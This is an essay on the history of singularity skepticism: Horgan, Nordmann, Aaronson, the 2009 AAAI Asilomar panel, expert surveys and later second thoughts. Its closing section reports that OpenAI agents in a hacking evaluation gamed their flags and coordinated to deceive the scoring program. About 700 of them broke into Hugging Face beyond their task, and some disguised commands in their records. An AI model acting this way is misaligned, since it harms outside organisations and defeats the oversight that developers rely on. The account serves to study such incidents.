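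AI Impacts adds that human-level AI doesn't save anyone's life by itself, whereas uploading might, so wishful thinking could still affect when forecasters expect uploading. Zorpette was mainly attacking those forecasts. He acknowledged that there were versions of the singularity without the "life-everlasting stuff", and his argument hardly applies to them. Even for uploading, his argument is a reason to check a forecaster's reasoning more carefully, but a forecaster who wants a prediction to come true may still be right.

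### Copying a brain

Horgan had a better argument than the one about religion. In the first part of his essay, which Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008) reprints, he agreed that within a decade supercomputers would exceed 10¹⁶ operations a second, Kurzweil's figure for the brain. But he objected that nobody knew how the brain turns electrical pulses into thoughts. "No one has the foggiest notion," the Nobel-winning neuroscientist Eric Kandel told him.

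Horgan called the missing knowledge the neural code. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian discovered that a touch neuron fires faster when pressed harder, so the rate of firing carries information. But the timing of the pulses may matter too. The sequences 010101 and 100011 contain the same number of pulses, so only a timing code would distinguish them. Other candidates involve large groups of neurons firing together. Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal code at all, and that brains seem to develop new codes as needed. Eight years later, in a Scientific American update titled *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan reported that the code was still unknown.

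The biologist Steven Rose proposed a thought experiment in which a "cerebroscope" records everything in a person's brain as they watch a red bus go by. Rose argued that the recording could not reveal what the person felt, because their response depended on their whole past, including a bus that nearly ran them over as a child. This shows how hard mind-reading would be, but it is less of a problem for uploading. A brain can be copied without being interpreted, and any effect the childhood incident still has must be stored somewhere in the tissue. Rose's suspicion that genes, hormones and other chemistry also process information is a stronger objection to uploading. If he was right, a copy would have to include them, and the brain's real capacity might be many orders of magnitude above 10¹⁶.

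The blogger at Thinking as a Hobby thought Horgan was too pessimistic about deciphering the neural code, since researchers already understood how a barn owl locates sounds from tiny differences in the timing of pulses. He saw no reason to assume that the rest of the brain would remain a mystery. His point is fair, but a barn owl's hearing is very different from human memory.

Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, expected conscious machines eventually, because they thought consciousness depended only on the laws of nature. Citing medical cases, they argued that consciousness doesn't require language, emotion, long-term memory or contact with the outside world. In their theory, it requires a system that has a huge number of possible states and can't be broken down into independent parts. A one-megapixel camera whose light sensors are each on or off has 2 to the power of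 a million possible states, but each sensor works alone, so the camera has no more experience than a single sensor.

Koch and Tononi were much less hopeful about copying a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists had published its complete wiring diagram in 1986, but more than twenty years later there was still no working model of its nervous system. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, and the strengths of its connections change all the time. Both men knew this kind of work first-hand, because they had built detailed simulations of brain tissue.

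Brooks also thought people were machines and that engineers would one day build others with real intelligence and emotions. In the extracts collected by Zorpette and Horgan, he expects this to happen gradually, over many generations of machines, and probably not to be complete before 2030. He set four goals for a machine, which were to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, use its hands like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, and an eight-year-old knows that her mother will look for chocolate where her mother left it, even if someone has since moved it. Brooks said that reaching all four goals might take ten years or a hundred. He did not fear a takeover, because he expected people to put the same technology into their own bodies and stay ahead of the machines.

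None of these doubts about the brain rules out superhuman AI. A machine can outperform a person without being conscious, and its designers can build it without copying a brain. Vinge replied similarly to Brooks in the same issue, pointing out that computing was only one of several routes. Horgan's evidence does weaken Kurzweil's timetable, which relied on brain research for the software.

### Nordmann's grandmother

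Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, rejected the claim that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of computing, though he had also watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it".

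Quiggin had made much the same observation in 2005, in a review he posted as John Q. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. But Quiggin saw a way for computing to speed up everything else. If people buy more than twice as much computing when its price halves, it takes a growing share of the economy, and more industries improve at the speed of computer chips. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, however good the chips become. Telephone and data services had already begun to improve at that speed around 1990, when their rate of technical progress rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%. Quiggin guessed that people would buy slightly more than twice as much. He doubted that the singularity was near, but he thought even a small chance of such growth was worth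 planning for.

Readers attacked Nordmann's account of history in the comments. One posted a list of well over a hundred changes since 1957, including pacemakers, shipping containers and GPS. Such lists don't settle much, because the result depends on what the compiler counts. The same reader made a better objection, that accelerating history would be evidence for a singularity but isn't required for one. A machine that can improve itself could bring one about even though cars got no faster for fifty years. Nordmann's example of his grandmother therefore counts against Kurzweil, whose dates depend on acceleration, but not against Good or Yudkowsky.

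Nordmann's second complaint was that enthusiasts applied Moore's law to fields where it doesn't hold. It held for chips partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Nobody was doing this for medicine or brain science. His main example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. He had heard people argue that at this rate such signals would be as fast as speech by 2020.

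"This rate" is ambiguous. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word and 8 bits to a letter, is 6,000 bits a minute. If the rate kept multiplying by 20 every four years, as it did between 2002 and 2006, it would pass that figure around 2013. If it rose by the same 9.5 bits each year, it would reach only 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. The 2020 date roughly matches a doubling every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law, and Nordmann objected to this kind of borrowing.

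Brain implants have since beaten the cautious projection but fallen far short of the others. In 2021 Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed man had typed 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. In 2023 Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco decoded a woman's attempts to speak at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary speech, though roughly a quarter of the words were wrong.

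| Letters per minute | Same ratio as 2002–2006 | Doubling every two years | Same yearly increase | Implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 380,000 | 900 | 23 | 90 |
| 2023 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 25 | 390 |

Nordmann also said that sending the bits took great concentration, and that a true link to the mind would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to brain activity. He was right about the second point. The implants avoid that problem by picking up the signals for moving a hand or a mouth.

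Finally, he argued that talk of the singularity diverts attention from the problems technology already causes. He blamed this partly on large research projects, in which experts have to trust colleagues from other fields and have little reason to challenge an exciting claim. Thinking as a Hobby found the idea of a distraction insulting to people who study the brain, but neither side measured how much attention was lost.

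### Centuries away?

Hofstadter was one of the less hostile sceptics. At the first summit, he asked for much more rigorous discussion, according to Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*. In IEEE Spectrum's poll, he said the singularity might happen someday but probably not in "the next couple of centuries". In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid".

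In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson agreed with Kurzweil that death and suffering are bad and that technology is the right way to fight them, but he thought this would take much longer. His first reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. He thought AI was full of such questions, and guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

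He also doubted that we would understand future machines as little as a dog understands us. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can imitate any other, only more slowly. A mind ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but we could still follow its history in slow motion. This is a good answer to the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can know anything about life after the singularity. It is less reassuring in practice, because a person would need 100,000 years to follow ten years of such a mind's thinking.

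Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Flight and atomic energy, he argued, had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved. On this view nobody could predict when AI would arrive, which also counts against Kurzweil's predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala made the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Solving it, they said, needed a new insight, and nobody could predict when that would happen. Steady engineering, such as the work behind Moore's law, is easier to forecast, but anyone who predicts the arrival of AI on that basis has to show that AI needs no new insight.

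### How the doubts have aged

The sceptics were most wrong about what computers would soon be able to do. In 2008 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, told Horgan that computers couldn't tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Within a few years they could learn to do so from labelled photographs, without anyone first deciphering the neural code. Chatbots have since surpassed Brooks's four-year-old at language. Pinker was right that processing power isn't enough by itself, but he underestimated its importance. Much of the progress since then came from training similar programs with far more computing power and data.

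Koch and Tononi proposed testing a computer for consciousness by having it describe what is happening in a picture. Their example was a film still of a liquor-store robbery, with a gunman, a man with his hands up and bottles on the shelves. They said no program came close to passing. Current AI models routinely describe such pictures, although the full test also requires that a judge be unable to tell the machine's descriptions from a person's for any scene. Few people would conclude that these models are conscious. The test was probably a mistake, because Koch and Tononi's own theory makes consciousness depend on how a system's parts are connected, which a good description can't show.

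Hofstadter's forecast of two centuries and Aaronson's of "many more centuries" have not yet been proved wrong, because AI still cannot do everything that people can. But they look far too long beside the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 for AI that meets a very demanding standard. Such long forecasts were not eccentric at the time. As late as April 2016, Markoff (2016), writing in the New York Times, called it a "misconception" in *When Is the Singularity?* that computers would outstrip people within many readers' lifetimes.

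The doubts about bodies and brains have held up much better. Robots still lack a six-year-old's general manual skill, as Moore might have expected. No robots repair cells in the bloodstream, and nobody has uploaded a person. In 2024 neuroscientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many, and research on the worm showed that a wiring diagram is only a first step towards uploading.

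Radical life extension is also behind schedule. In 2005 Quiggin noted that Kurzweil claimed a daily regime of pills had given him a biological age of 40, but that he looked in his early fifties in his book's jacket photograph. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says this "doesn't seem to have worked out". Kurzweil now says that by 2029, when he will be 81, medical progress will give diligent people back a year of life expectancy for every year they live.

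## The AI researchers' panel of 2008–2009

Most of the sceptics in magazines and on blogs spoke only for themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, asked a group of prominent AI researchers for a joint answer. They also doubted the singularity, and in August 2009 the panel's chairs published a short report saying so. But the researcher who led the panel's work on the subject thought a singularity was certain to come.

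### Why Horvitz called the panel

Horvitz told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would sooner or later "have to make some sort of statement or assessment" in response to "the rising voice of the technorati" and to people who were very worried about intelligent machines. He believed something had changed in the previous five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and their ideas resonated with the Rapture. Horgan and Zorpette had made the same comparison to dismiss the singularity, but Horvitz concluded that scientists had to respond to it.

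In its description of the study, AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, respond to fears of losing control of them, and judge whether researchers needed guidelines. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) took the newspaper's report to mean that the meeting was not "terribly interesting". Two weeks later, after reading AAAI's description, the blogger added, "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed."

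### Asilomar again

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including both chairs. David McAllester led a subgroup on the pace of AI and its control, Milind Tambe led one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, the panel met in private in late February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The New York Times dated the meeting to 25 February. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, a page on Horvitz's website, gives 21–22 February, which is more likely to be right because Horvitz organised the meeting. Nineteen of the 25 members appear in the group photograph.

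Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from their own machine ethics community had attended. The panel did include people with wider interests, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but not the researchers who had thought most about how to make machines behave well.

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its history. In 1975 biologists had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of combining genes from different organisms. They had paused some experiments because of possible dangers, and the meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman wrote that they shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and wanted to produce an equally clear report. They said the likeness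 ended there, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem in a fast-moving field, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

### What the panel concluded

The interim report describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Horvitz and Selman treated Kurzweil as the main voice of a utopian view and traced the opposite fear to novels and films about rebellious robots. Their account leaves out Yudkowsky and Hibbard, who had argued in some detail that a machine's goals could make it dangerous, although the panel did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion.

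McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to problems that people could act on sooner. The panel agreed that more research was needed into how to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's possible behavior. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and of the different forms it might take, so that researchers could do technical work on how likely and how risky each form was. These recommendations conflicted, because if researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was too early to assure the public that the likelihood was low.

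The panel was more specific about nearer dangers. It imagined malware that could learn and reason about a person or an organisation over a long period, then secretly do costly damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they recommended research on security and cryptography before one happened. They also wanted AI methods that would protect people's privacy, and machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly. The panel also discussed who should be legally liable when an autonomous system that chooses medical treatments or military targets does unforeseen harm.

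Another worry was machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz himself had built and recently demonstrated a system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother reported that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A doctor told him it was wonderful that the system responded to emotion, adding, "I have no time for that."

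The interim report contains no forecast of when any of this might happen, although AAAI had asked for one. Tambe's subgroup had "timing" in its title, but Horvitz and Selman described the subgroup's subject as "shorter-term challenges".

### The headline and the article

The New York Times ran its article on 25 July, ten days after the panel's first public briefing and before the interim report came out. The headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", was almost the opposite of the panel's view. The article opened by describing scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

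Further down, the article was close to what Horvitz and Selman later published. It said the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and did not expect intelligence to arise spontaneously from the internet. They worried instead about crime, lost jobs and weapons. They asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesiser that passed for human, or with software that mined smartphones for personal information. They agreed that robots able to kill on their own already existed or soon would.

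Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that he had gone into the meeting optimistic, believing that Kurzweil and Bill Joy were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak up about these issues, especially about how much data companies and others were collecting on people's lives. His change of mind was mostly about privacy, but Horvitz did mention that some research might need a high-security laboratory, so the newspaper's account of the panel's concern about control had some basis.

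### A dissenter in charge

A few days after the article appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with McAllester in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not name a date, but he said the singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers. People would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the "AI chain reaction", his name for an intelligence explosion, which he thought machines would need in order to do everything people can.

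McAllester's opinion matters because he chaired the subgroup that dealt with the intelligence explosion. The report's phrase "overall skepticism" is consistent with some dissent, but readers could not tell from it that a dissenter had chaired this subgroup. According to the programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Tambe and Waltz spoke at the public briefing in Pasadena, but McAllester did not. The reason may have been ordinary, such as a clash of dates.

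Fortnow rejected McAllester's view. He believed that people have a self-awareness and a power of reasoning beyond any machine, so there would never be a singularity, but he gave no argument for this belief. Several readers asked him what a brain does that a computer can't, and one compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. People now converse easily with computers, which supports McAllester on the first milestone, but nobody has shown his chain reaction running without human help.

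### How good was the reassurance?

Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and recorded no vote. They advised scientists to share the reasons for their comfort but hardly explained those reasons themselves. In 2010 one reader complained online that they had found nothing from the panel to justify its position. The report was still influential as the judgment of well-known experts. Hanson cited it as a reason not to be alarmed when he debated Yudkowsky in 2011, according to a viewer's notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

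The main reason it does give is slow progress. In 2009 this was a good reason not to treat AI as an emergency. The members had seen many hopes for their field disappointed, and they could do more about malware or liability than about a machine nobody knew how to build. But slow progress in the past is weak evidence about the long term, which was the panel's subject. Good argued that progress would speed up once machines could do the research, so both he and his critics would expect a steady record until then.

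The panel seems never to have published a final report, which might have supplied the missing argument. Horvitz and Selman (2012) still described it as not yet issued when they reprinted the interim report in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. As of 2026, AAAI's page has the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena but no final report.

The reprint came with two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, read the report as a sign of the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might come soon, perhaps through ideas borrowed from neuroscience, such as "deep machine learning". He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was friendlier to the report and especially agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines. He considered this, along with continued discussion, the most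 important way to get a good outcome.

### What other experts thought

In several surveys from the period, experts estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Their answers varied widely depending on who was asked. The table draws on AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which includes an early survey by Bainbridge and an online one by the futurist entrepreneur Bruce Klein. It also draws on two reports by people who ran surveys themselves, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011).

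| Survey | Who answered | What they were dating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies, few of them in AI | Machines equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Academics, mostly not working on general AI | Computers that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% over 50 years away, 41% never |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
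| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 attendees | AI that passes the Turing test | 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 attendees | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

The AGI-09 conference took place in Washington a week or two after the Asilomar meeting and drew people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Of the 21 who answered, 11 were academics, including six doctoral students. The others included researchers at companies and independent organisations, an administrator and a patent attorney. AI Impacts notes that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant knowledge but also the strongest bias, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

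Goertzel and colleagues also asked whether the first machine to pass the Turing test would be bad for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% in all three cases. So some professional AI researchers shared a fear that Horvitz and Selman associated with novels and films, though the sample was tiny.

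Goertzel and colleagues concluded that all three surveys they discussed (their own, Klein's and the one at AI@50) suggested that many informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. The AI@50 result hardly supports this, because 82% of the academics surveyed there thought it was more than fifty years away or impossible. The Asilomar panel had more in common with those academics than with the AGI-09 attendees, and its scepticism was probably typical of established AI researchers. None of the surveys included a question about whether an intelligence explosion would follow, so they can't settle whether the panel was right to doubt one.

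### Second thoughts

According to Selman's slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings came from outside the field, and the panel found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman gave machine perception as the main cause. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply the sights and sounds. He said that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove around "blind". Neural networks then became able to recognize images and sounds. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. Selman took this as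 evidence for Moravec's view that hardware was the main obstacle. He added that nobody had anticipated the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This badly weakens the panel's argument from slow progress, because its members did not foresee the change only a few years ahead.

Selman still saw no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain a dangerous experiment in a laboratory, but it is much harder to restrict a method such as face recognition, which has many uses. He suggested building safeguards into AI systems instead, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI to monitor them.

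Horvitz shifted his position more cautiously. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study that would report on AI every five years for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the idea to the AAAI panel and listed 18 topics for the study, including the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether such a loss was possible, how it might happen and what research would help to prevent it, and he did not repeat the earlier statement that it was unlikely. But he also wrote that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted", and he worried that fear might slow or stop valuable research. He thought delays in adopting useful AI would probably continue to do more harm than the things people feared.

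AI100's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), was as reassuring as the panel had been. Its 17 authors included Rodney Brooks and five members of the AAAI panel. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. They also wrote that each application of AI typically needed years of specialised research. That was true in 2016, but a single model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions.

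AAAI returned to the subject with a new presidential panel, which published its report in March 2025. This time the panel also surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The first figure concerns only one route to AGI, and the survey predates the models of 2026. Still, the new panel reported how large the majority was, which the 2009 panel never did.

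Sheila McIlraith, who was at Asilomar in 2009, now chairs the committee that runs the One Hundred Year Study. The study's third report came out in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises it in one line, describing AI as a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". Constantin's (2026) press account, in *Stanford AI100 report*, instead emphasised the finding that scaling is reaching its limits. Both may be true, but neither resembles the "relatively graceful" progress of 2009.

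### Loss of control in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and one found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

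They soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them for this, so they organised large projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and involved about 700 agents. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway. Some also disguised commands in their own records, though only on a small scale.

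The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says it cut nothing important without disclosing it. These limits affect the finer details more than the main finding, which rests on the messages and about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote.

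The incident shows that a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents at once, and that the agents can cooperate to harm an outside organisation. In 2009 the panel had imagined criminals and hostile governments using AI for such attacks, but not AI systems starting them on their own. It is harder to say whether this was the "large-scale loss of control" that the panel doubted, because Horvitz and Selman never defined the phrase. The agents were trying to get a passing score, they ran on OpenAI's computers, and their activity died down after many of their runs ended. They did not set off an intelligence explosion or threaten humanity's survival.

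One case can't show how often such incidents happen or whether a worse one will follow, but this one was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.
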